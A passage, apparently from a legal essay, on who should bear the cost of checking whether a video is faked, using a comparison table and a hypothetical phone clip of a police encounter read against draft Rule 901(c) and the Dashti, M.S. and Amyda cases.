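| Cheapest useful check | Compare the clip with the stored original and its log | Compare the clip with the officers' own footage |
| Who can make that check cheaply | The police | The police |
| Who pays first under draft Rule 901(c) | The defendant, or the court if it agrees | The city |
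| Who pays if the judge finds enough evidence of fakery | The prosecution | The injured man |

The police can make the easiest check in both cases, because officers' cameras recorded the same minute as the passer-by. A judge could therefore require the city to produce that footage before hearing its doubts about the phone clip. Dashti lowers the threshold for an objector who cannot get access to the evidence, and the same reasoning supports raising it for one who has a better recording and has not produced it. If the city replied that every camera was off, the judge would have good reason to doubt an objection that relied on the lack of other footage.

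The courts that heard *M.S.* and *Amyda* might disagree about the phone clip if the passer-by stayed anonymous. In New York, the injured man could still authenticate it, since he was there. If he had died, as Alex Pretti did, the officers might be the only people able to testify to what happened, and they would have little reason to vouch for the clip. His family could show that the street and his clothes matched, which might satisfy the Iowa court, but a New York judge could find that this was not enough.
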